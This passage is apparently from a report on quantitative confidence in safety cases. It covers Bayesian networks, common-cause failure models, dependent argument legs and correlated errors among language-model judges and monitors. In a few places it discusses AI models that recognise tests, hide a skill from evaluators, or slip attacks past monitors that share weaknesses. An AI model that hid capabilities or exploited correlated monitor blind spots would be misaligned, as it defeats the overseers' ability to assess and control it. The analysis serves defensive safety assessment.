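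The nodes fell into three groups, covering the quality of the requirements, the design process and the specification itself. Many came in pairs, with one hidden node and one observable node. For example, the assessor could not observe how thoroughly the manufacturer had checked the specification, but could read the manufacturer's reports. Other observable nodes included the designers' reputation, how many of their similar systems had already been licensed, and commercial pressure to save resources.

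The assessor supplied the numbers. For small tables, they filled in the entries directly. For most nodes, they started with how often each outcome had occurred in earlier safety systems they knew, then corrected for the small sample and for peculiarities of those systems.

With average designers and a moderately complex problem, the network gave a 36% chance that the specification was awful or unsatisfactory. An unsatisfactory impression of the manufacturer's checks raised this to 61%, while a good impression lowered it only to 25%. The good impression had less effect because the assessor expected manufacturers' reports to look good in any case. These results depended on fixed values for several nodes because the assessor had not finished the largest table.

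Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, completed the network, which had 28 nodes, 15 of them normally observable. They then entered observations in rough order from least to most favourable. At one step, the evidence improved but the probability of an "awful" specification jumped from 15% to 46%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that such a jump may reveal a mistake in a table, or a consequence of the expert's beliefs that the expert had not noticed. The combined probability of the two worst ratings hardly changed, from 99.8% to 99.5%, so most of the increase in "awful" came from the other of those two ratings.

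Neither report claims that the network predicts which systems are safe. Littlewood and colleagues call the completed network a "first, unvalidated version". They tried to check that it matches the expert's beliefs, but not that those beliefs match the world. They also wonder whether experts' beliefs are as precise as the numbers they supply, or whether experts produce that precision because the method requires it. Fenton and colleagues thought the main potential benefit was making an assessor's reasoning explicit so that other experts could criticise it. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for that, but they do if a developer wants to quote the final figure in a safety case.

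### Filling the tables

The largest table in the nuclear network was for the performance of the design process. This node had three states and five parents, and its table needed 324 entries. Of these, 216 could be chosen freely, since the probabilities for each combination of parent states must add up to 1. Tables grow quickly as parents are added, and a node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 combinations of parent states.

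Littlewood and colleagues dealt with the large table by ranking the parent nodes by importance. The assessor filled in an 81-entry table for the top three, and a simple formula then adjusted those probabilities slightly according to the other two. For another node, the assessor gave probabilities for awful, middling and wonderful specifications and interpolated between them. Fenton and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are better than trying to enumerate every value "in one heroic session", but concede that the shortcuts assume a regularity that may not exist.

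A noisy-OR table is a more systematic shortcut. It suits a node whose parents are separate causes, each able to produce the effect without the others. The assessor gives one probability pᵢ for each cause, and a "leak" for the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The product includes only the causes that are present. Ten causes then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

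In the AI example, the effect is that the test misses a capability. The leak is the miss rate with neither flaw, 5%. With only an unreliable grader, the miss rate is 40%, so p for the grader is 0.37 (1 − 0.95 × 0.63 = 0.40). Similarly, p for weak elicitation is 0.58. With both flaws, the formula gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.63 × 0.42, or about 75%, as in the table. The assessor therefore had to judge only three of the four miss rates.

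The noisy-OR formula assumes that each cause's chance of producing the effect does not depend on which other causes are present. If a model could hide a skill only from testers whose elicitation was weak, a noisy-OR table would overstate the danger of hiding when elicitation was good. The assessor would have to fill in those entries separately.

### Why an argument diagram is not a network

Software can turn a safety case's diagram of claims into a Bayesian network. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a method by Denney, Pai and Habli does this by drawing an arrow from each subclaim to the claim it supports, so the network has the same shape as the argument. It also adds nodes for whether the argument is sufficient and whether its context is appropriate.

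They object that the argument diagram does not contain the dependencies that a network is meant to represent. In their own example, the diagram shows the correct specification, the correct oracle and the passed tests as separate supports for the claim that the software is correct, with nothing connecting the specification to the oracle. Whoever builds the network has to know that testers derive the oracle from the specification, and add that arrow. Without it, the calculated probability that an incorrect system passes would be 5.9% instead of 13.7%, as shown earlier.

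Standard patterns can also give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway tested a method by Zhao and colleagues that builds a network for each step of an argument from a fixed template. They applied it to an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated every listed hazard. When they cut confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. It should have fallen much further, because the argument is nearly worthless if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

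Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, also convert arguments into networks, but choose a probability table for each type of step. If either of two subclaims is enough to support the claim, they use a noisy-OR without a leak. With full trust in both steps, confidences of 0.5 and 0.75 combine to 0.875, because the doubts of 0.5 and 0.25 multiply to 0.125. If the claim needs both subclaims, they use their own "noisy-AND", in which each subclaim has a weight. Full confidence in both subclaims gives the claim a confidence equal to the average weight.

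This last rule is awkward when one subclaim has a weight of 1 and the other is nearly irrelevant, with a weight of 0.1, because complete confidence in both then gives only 55% confidence in the claim. The weight measures both how much a subclaim matters and how well the step is justified, and one can be low when the other is high.

Automatic conversion still saves work, and it keeps the network in line with the argument as the safety case changes. It could produce a first draft, and people who know the system could then add the missing arrows. Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend using simple rules of combination for most steps and building a network by hand only where the subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways, as Littlewood and Wright did for testing combined with formal verification. A sketch of the network should be enough to show which steps these are.

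### Networks for AI risk thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks for the larger question of whether an AI model has made cyber risk intolerable. AI developers' safety policies describe risk thresholds mostly in words. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker's ability. The proposal, from the University of California, Berkeley, would break such a threshold into measurable nodes. The final node would give probabilities for states such as low, medium, high and intolerable risk, and these would change as new evidence arrived.

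Their worked example concerns phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. The network estimates the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. Some nodes describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as email filtering. Their sample threshold concerns AI shifting attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope. To address that threshold, the network would need further nodes for what happens after someone opens the email and how quickly organisations recover.

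The inputs would include capability tests, red-team results, threat intelligence, incident records and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample, whose size reflects the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of employees would open a certain type of email, and gives this estimate the weight of ten cases. If a trial then finds that 30 of 90 employees open it, the combined estimate is (2 + 30)/(10 + 90), or 32%. This is close to the trial's result because the trial has nine times the weight of the expert's estimate. Without a trial, the network would use the expert's 20%.

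Real data are harder to use than this suggests. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The count does not show how many involved AI. Jackson and colleagues also note that security companies may overstate a threat to increase demand for their products. The researchers found plenty of information for small trial networks, but no standard method for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities.

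They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI ran its simulations largely on estimators' judgements, and a network will produce a probability from any complete set of tables, however poor the evidence behind them. A network's real advantage is that it represents dependence explicitly and updates every node when evidence about one changes.

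A more basic obstacle is that a standard network can't contain loops, such as when attackers change their methods in response to better defences and defenders respond in turn. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that modellers can add separate nodes for each period, so that this month's defences affect next month's attacks. This greatly increases the number of probabilities someone has to supply. Modellers can instead keep the network static and rebuild it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

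Like other AI risk models, a Bayesian network could be validated only through partial tests. Jackson and colleagues suggest asking whether experts recognise the structure, whether the network omits important variables, and whether it would have predicted known incidents from the information available beforehand. One incident that could be used for this last test is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A network that gave such a campaign a negligible probability would need revising. Even an accurate network would not determine what probability of severe harm is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a decision for society, and note that the people exposed to the risk often don't control it.

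## Counting safety arguments that can fail together

A developer offers three argument legs for one claim, and an assessor gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. If the legs are independent, all three are wrong with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Now suppose that a fifth of each leg's doubt comes from one cause that would defeat all three, such as a misunderstanding of what the dangerous skill looks like. This cause has a probability of 0.02, and each leg has a further 0.08 of doubt of its own:

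P(all three fail) ≈ 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

The result is about 20 times the figure for independent legs, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth leg with the same weakness would lower the result only to 0.0200. Adding one that the shared cause could not affect would lower it to 0.0041, even if that leg had a 20% chance of being wrong. A weak argument can therefore lower the result more than a strong one if only the strong one shares the existing legs' weakness.

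### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A simple way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to its whole group. If each of n components fails with probability p:

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The three-leg example has a beta of 0.2. Other values give these results:

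| Beta | Chance that all three legs fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

Even a beta of 1% doubles the result, so an assessor who multiplies the three doubts is relying on almost perfect independence.

The model is crude. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to reliability software, explains that the model assumes a shared cause always disables the whole group, never only part of it. If the cause in the example could defeat only two of the three legs, the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 380 instead of 1 in 49. The assessor should check which legs each cause could defeat before applying one beta to a whole safety case.

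Beta covers shared causes that the fault tree leaves out, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both emergency generators. Analysts don't need it for a shared cause they can draw in the tree, as they did with the cooling pump that both generators depended on. With a beta of 2%, the chance that both generators fail to start rises from 0.0009 to about 0.0015.

### Estimating beta from failure records

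Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling such failures to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. American nuclear analysts now mostly use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which allows for partial failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how Idaho National Laboratory estimates the factors from a database that it maintains for the NRC. Each alpha factor is a ratio of counts:

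αₖ = (failure events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events in the group)

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107. In a group of two pumps, 10,000 failure events would include 107 that disabled both and 9,893 that disabled one. The double failures account for 214 of the 10,107 failed pumps, so beta is about 2.1%.

The ratio varies with the cause and the type of equipment. Among pump failures with environmental causes, such as extreme temperatures or debris, α₂ is 0.0347, more than three times the general figure. Ma and colleagues report that starting estimates for strainers are well above the average for all components, while those for pumps and generators are 40–70% below it. Because the estimates differ this much between types of equipment, an AI developer has no good reason to apply a figure for pumps to safety arguments.

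Even nuclear data on common-cause events are becoming scarce. The database recorded 164 events in the five years from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make and think analysts may need a new method.

AI developers have far fewer failures to count. Nobody keeps a database of AI safety arguments that turned out to be wrong, and most of the arguments are too recent for anyone to know whether they were. They also differ too much to pool. The NRC applies common-cause failure models to groups of similar components, whereas a capability test and an audit for hidden goals have little in common. A new AI model can also change how likely the arguments are to fail together.

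A developer could estimate how often the legs of the argument fail together by training models to hide a known skill and applying every leg to each model. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test about 300 such models without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that the legs all miss the skill together less than 1% of the time. The result would also apply only to skills about as hard to find as the hidden ones.

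Ma and colleagues recommend that when one digital failure could disable several control systems in a nuclear plant, analysts represent that dependence explicitly in the risk model instead of relying on a general ratio. The same approach suits AI safety cases, where an assessor can name many of the shared causes and use an assumed beta only for the rest.

### Why separate teams still fail together

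Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multi-version programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on a few of them.

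Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. This chance is higher for hard inputs than for easy ones. If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any one input, so both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

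The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose θ is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and zero for the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many, even if the teams didn't copy each other or make the same mistake.

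Attackers make this worse because they can look for the hard inputs. An attacker who sent only inputs from the hard 1% would defeat both programs once in every 100 attempts.

### Two estimates with one unknown in common

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also applies when two estimates depend on the same unknown quantity. If the two emergency generators are the same model, an engineer might think their shared failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The probability that both fail is 0.0001 at the low rate and 0.0025 at the high rate, which averages 0.0013. Squaring the average rate of 3% gives only 0.0009, and the difference of 0.0004 is the variance of the unknown rate.

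The generators in this example may be physically independent. The dependence comes from the engineer's ignorance, because seeing one fail would give the engineer reason to expect more failures from the other.

Capability tests by one team have the same structure. Let there be an 80% chance that the team's elicitation is good, in which case each test misses the skill 5% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is weak, in which case each misses it 60% of the time. A single test then misses the skill 16% of the time. Multiplying the miss rates would suggest that two tests both miss it 2.6% of the time, but the correct figure is:

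0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074

Measuring the quality of the elicitation would remove this dependence. The developer could then put the two tests' combined miss rate at 0.25% if the elicitation was good, or 36% if it was weak. A study of the elicitation method can therefore be more useful than a third test that relies on it.

### A network with two argument legs

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated what a second leg adds when the assumptions behind the two legs are linked. The claim is that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. One leg is a test of the system, and the other is a formal verification, which is a mathematical check that the system meets its specification. Their Bayesian network has six variables:

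- **S**: the system's true probability of failure on demand
- **Z**: whether the specification is correct
- **O**: whether the test oracle is correct
- **T**: whether the tests find a failure
- **V**: whether the verification succeeds
- **C**: whether the assessor accepts the claim

As in Bloomfield and Rushby's network, the specification influences both the system and the oracle. The verification result depends on the system and the specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system passes its tests if the oracle is wrong and passes verification if the specification is wrong.

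In one of their examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. The system has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and a 20% chance if it is not. Verification against a correct specification gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The system then passes 4,602 tests, the verification, or both. The middle row of the table is their example, and the other two rows apply their formula to weaker and stronger dependence.

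| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

In the middle row, adding verification to the tests lowers the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%, whereas multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.9%. Multiplication is too optimistic even in the top row, where it would give 0.8%, because it counts the assessor's initial confidence in the system twice.

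In the bottom row, successful verification makes the assessor less confident. Only half of the systems with a correct specification pass verification, but all of those with a wrong one do. A pass therefore raises the chance of a wrong specification from 20% to 33%. Since a wrong specification here always comes with a wrong oracle, the pass also casts doubt on the clean test results.

Littlewood and Wright searched for more extreme cases by computer. In one, verification alone raises confidence in the claim from 80.0% to 96.6%, and testing alone raises it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. This result depends on some implausible beliefs, including near-certainty that the specification is correct, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold them. They did not find a case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a successful verification.

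Their most favourable example needs a correction. Each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%, which they describe as a reduction of almost two thirds. They state that the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle have a covariance of +0.075, so the two tend to be right or wrong together. But the probabilities in their table give a covariance of −0.075. The oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is correct and only 29% of the time when it is not, which is implausible if testers derive the oracle from the specification. With a covariance of +0.075, their formula leaves 9.1% doubt after both legs, a reduction of only about a quarter.

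### Diversity in the assumptions

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) includes a simpler model that separates doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions. For example, an argument leg based on testing assumes that the tests represent real use. If the assumption holds, the leg supports the claim with 90% confidence. If it does not, the model treats the claim as false. With a 10% chance that the assumption is false, confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

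A second argument leg protects against a false assumption in the first. The table shows confidence in the claim with two testing legs, and with one testing leg and one formal proof. If the proof's assumption holds, the claim is certain. Each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false. The 94.5% and the lower 90% in the last column come from extending Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculation to dependent assumptions.

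| Chance that both assumptions are false | Two testing legs | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 81% | 90% |

In the bottom row, adding a second testing leg does not raise confidence, and neither does adding testing to the proof. Confidence with two testing legs can never exceed 90% in this model, because it is no higher when both assumptions are true than when only one is.

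Bloomfield and Littlewood expect assumptions to be dependent for much the same reason that software failures are. If a developer's tests turn out not to represent real use, that suggests its engineers do not understand the problem well, so the specification may be wrong too. A developer could try to design a second leg that avoids the known weaknesses of the first, so that the two are less likely to fail together than independent legs would be. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this would probably require weaker assumptions and therefore more evidence.

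Having many independent-minded people check a result is not enough to prevent overconfidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked one another's work but were still overconfident about the accuracy of their results.

### Shared causes in AI safety cases

AI safety cases often rely on the same people, tools and models in several places. The table lists four common overlaps.

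| Shared cause | What can fail together | Evidence or safeguard less exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| One automated grader | Capability tests, red-team results and the measured accuracy of a monitor | A sample of answers that people grade without seeing the automated verdicts |
| One base model used as both system and monitor | The system's judgement that an action is harmless and the monitor's judgement of the same action | A monitor from another developer, or a fixed limit on what the system can access |
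| A weakness in elicitation | Hacking tasks, trials with novices and comparisons with earlier models | Tests by an outside team with its own methods and budget |
| One team's assumptions | The list of attacks, the tests based on it and the safeguards chosen to stop them | A second team that lists routes to harm before seeing the first team's list |

A model that recognises tests is another shared cause, since it could mislead every leg that depends on its behaviour during testing.

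Similar overlaps exist among methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if the layers always fail together. They also compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, although with notable variation.

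Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, so it cannot provide a value for beta. But it supports the idea that a less reliable technique may deserve research priority if it fails under different conditions from other techniques. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case circumstances change.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade tests and monitor other models, so it matters whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.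 A model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

Those percentages show how similar the errors are, but not how often two models fail on the same question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. Each model judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

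Variation in item difficulty, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss any items that are easy for people but hard for all current models.

The pattern continues with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Weaker open models shared fewer of their errors with one another and with the strongest models.

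Copies of a single model offer the least protection. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that increasing a jury from one to five copies of a small Qwen3 model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Forecasts have similar problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

The table uses the earlier formula for clustered test runs to convert the average correlations into an equivalent number of independent models. A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide.

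| Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | About 1 | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* |
| Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
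| Five open models, each with two kinds of prompt | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |

The forecasting figure probably overstates the models' shared mistakes. If every forecaster reasonably gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, they all have the same error, although none reasoned badly. This effect can't explain the whole figure, because it also applies to human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

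A correlation ρ also gives the chance that two monitors both miss an attack, if each misses a share p:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when their misses are independent, 2.9% when the correlation between them is 0.21, and 6.0% when it is 0.56. For rare failures, the correlation plays nearly the same role as beta. These correlation measurements are the closest thing AI has to nuclear failure counts, but they were made using ordinary questions. An attacker looking for inputs that fool both monitors could produce a much stronger correlation.

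When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Neither independence nor individual accuracy determines how often the whole group misses an attack, so a developer choosing monitors has to measure that rate.

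An average correlation can also hide a group of models that fail together. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues took some questions on which judges with a known bias favoured the correct answer, then reversed the answer key so that the favoured answer was wrong. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but only 79% of its most confident verdicts were right. Checking which models fail on the same items would reveal such a group.

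Adding models may not help with the errors that most need catching. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which one automated judge was confident but wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, so cases in which every model disagrees with the reference are worth rechecking.

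### A procedure for dependent legs

An assessor can handle dependence in four steps.

1. **List the shared causes.** For each leg, write down the people, data, models, tools and assumptions behind it. Anything that appears under two or more legs is a possible shared cause.
2. **Condition on each cause.** Estimate the probability of the cause and, assuming it is present, the chance that each leg fails. Then make the same estimates for the case in which none of the causes is present.
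3. **Bound what remains.** The list will be incomplete, so work out how high the result could be if the remaining doubts overlapped completely.
4. **Report several degrees of dependence.** Show the result for independent legs, for the listed causes alone, and for stronger dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend "what if" calculations when nobody knows how subclaims are correlated.

In an invented example, a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous hacking skill. The three legs are a set of hacking tasks, a trial with human novices and an outside audit. The assessor lists two shared causes of failure, which are weak elicitation and a mistaken picture of how attackers would use the model. For simplicity, the assessor assumes the two do not occur together.

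| Situation | Probability | Tasks fail | Trial fails | Audit fails | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.0020 |
| Mistaken picture of attackers | 4% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.0072 |
| Neither | 86% | 3% | 4% | 8% | 0.0001 |

Each situation contributes its probability multiplied by the three failure rates. Each leg still has about a 10% chance of failing overall, as in this section's first example, but the chance that all three fail is now 0.0093.

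The mistaken picture of attackers is less likely than weak elicitation, but it contributes over three quarters of that figure because it weakens the audit as well as the tests. If a second team reduced the chance of this mistake from 4% to 1%, the total would fall to about 0.004. Adding another set of hacking tasks with the same weaknesses would lower the total only to about 0.005.

If neither listed cause is present, all three legs fail together at most 3% of the time, because that is how often the most reliable one fails. The last row of the next table also allows for the legs' failures to overlap completely when a listed cause is present.

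| Assumption about dependence | Chance that all three legs fail |
|---|---|
| Every leg is independent | 0.001 |
| Only the listed causes are shared | 0.009 |
| An unlisted cause also accounts for a fifth of the 3% | 0.014 |
| The remaining doubts overlap completely | 0.035 |
| The doubts overlap completely in all three situations | 0.056 |

If the acceptable chance that every leg fails is 5%, the developer has to rule out only the most extreme dependence between legs. At 1%, the argument passes only if the assessor has found nearly every important shared cause of failure. The developer then needs either evidence that the assessor has done so or another leg that relies on different people, tools and assumptions.

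## Checking whether the calculation can be trusted

A calculation can give a figure for the top claim even if its inputs or its rule make no sense. To test how easily this happens, Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, collected fifteen papers proposing twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related theory, and one uses weighted averages.

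### How the NASA study worked

For each technique, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the original paper's worked example. They then changed a few inputs and checked whether the new result was plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the technique.

They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three did not pass either, because two had no worked example that anyone could reproduce and the example for the third was too unclear to modify.

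Six of the nine techniques let strong evidence hide evidence that was missing or unfavourable. The other three each had their own faults. One assessed the frequency of failures separately from their severity, so it could not distinguish a system with frequent trivial failures from one with frequent catastrophic failures. Another rated a list of hazards partly on whether there was information about the competence of the staff who compiled it. A list compiled by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn the top rating, because that record counts as information.

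Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system until strong, direct evidence shows that the results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. A counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, but not how often. They accept that an imperfect technique might still be better than the alternatives, but say that only experiments or historical studies could establish this.

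Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the techniques, unlike their own method, don't check whether an argument is sound before calculating confidence in it. Three of the tests show how much this check achieves.

### One weak subclaim among many

The first test uses a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which scores how far the evidence is sufficient to support each claim. In the modified example, a system is safe because its developers have dealt with 21 hazards. Twenty of the hazards have a score of 0.8 and one has 0.815, so the average is 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then suppose that engineers entered the wrong premises into the proof for one hazard, which cuts its score to 0.05:

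(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The technique still accepts the argument. Someone could use that result to justify not investigating the faulty proof, even though the system is safe only if every hazard is under control.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that no assessor would judge a subclaim with so little support to be true, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average. This settles the example, but a subclaim that narrowly passes would still be included in the average. Suppose assessors judge twenty subclaims true, with 95% confidence in nineteen and 70% in the last. The average is 93.75%, but confidence that all twenty are true cannot exceed 70%. The check therefore depends on how much confidence an assessor needs before calling a subclaim true, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no figure for this in their reply.

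Multiplying confidences causes the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway tested Cyra and Górski's technique, which does something close to multiplication, on an argument about twenty hazards. The assessor was certain that four were under control, had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique gave very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same rating when nineteen hazards were certainly under control and there was almost no evidence that the last one was. A cut-off strict enough to reject the argument that lacked evidence for one hazard would also reject the one with realistic doubts.

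### Splitting one subclaim into ten

The second test concerns how an author happens to divide up a claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, a claim rests on two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50%. The author then replaces the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%:

Before: (95% + 50%) / 2 = 72.5%

After: (10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%

The system and the evidence are the same, but confidence has risen by 18 percentage points.

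The example in the NASA report merges 19 of the 21 hazards into one, and Graydon and Holloway report that the score falls from 0.765 to 0.079. However, they divided the total for the three remaining hazards by 21, and dividing by three gives 0.555. This is a large change from only regrouping hazards, but the argument would probably still pass, because the technique rejects only arguments with high uncertainty relative to their score.

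Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived. They argue that real claims divide naturally, and that an author who split one test campaign into ten would have less confidence in each part. Even with that lower confidence, the average would still depend on how the campaign was split. Suppose the 95% came from 3,000 failure-free runs supporting a failure rate below 0.1%. A tenth of those runs would support the same rate with only 26% confidence, so the average would drop from 72.5% to 28%.

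If the author splits the claim rather than the evidence, confidence in each part should be at least as high as confidence in the whole claim. For example, anyone who is 95% confident that ten statements are all true must be at least 95% confident in each.

Splitting the weight along with the claim does solve the problem. If the original subclaim carried half the weight, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average allows for this, but someone has to justify the weights. Graydon and Holloway found that every example that weighted hazards weighted them equally, although hazards differ in severity and in how likely they are to cause an accident.

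### A hazard list that nobody believes

In the third test, doubt about the hazard list hardly changed the output of Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian network. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%.

One table in the network causes this. If the list is incomplete but the missing information is obtainable, the table still gives an 80% chance that the premises are adequate. If the information is not obtainable, the chance is 100%. The whole calculation then reduces to:

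confidence = 0.9 × [1 − 0.2 × P(list incomplete) × P(information obtainable)]

The 0.9 is the confidence that the developers have eliminated the listed hazards. The published results match a 20% chance that the information is obtainable, but the printed input is 85%. Using 85% would lower confidence to 74.7%. No values for these two probabilities could bring confidence below 72%, which is far too high for a system whose hazards are mostly unknown.

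Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a side-claim at 0.01% would fail the soundness check. They would also multiply the 90% by the confidence in the list, which gives 89.9% for a list at 99.9% and 76.5% for one at 85%. The multiplication matters more here than the check, because an assessor might accept a list despite being only 60% confident in it. The network would then give 88.6%, while multiplication would give 54%. The 54% depends on a further judgement, since multiplying assumes that an incomplete list leaves no confidence in safety.

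Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, trace such failures to a general feature of these networks, which is that they need a probability that the conclusion is true when a premise is false. People can rarely estimate that probability reliably. Their method leaves these cases out and calculates only a lower limit on confidence. They also point out that none of the twelve techniques defines what it means for a claim to be true or to follow from its premises. Two experts who both say "90%" may therefore mean different things by it.

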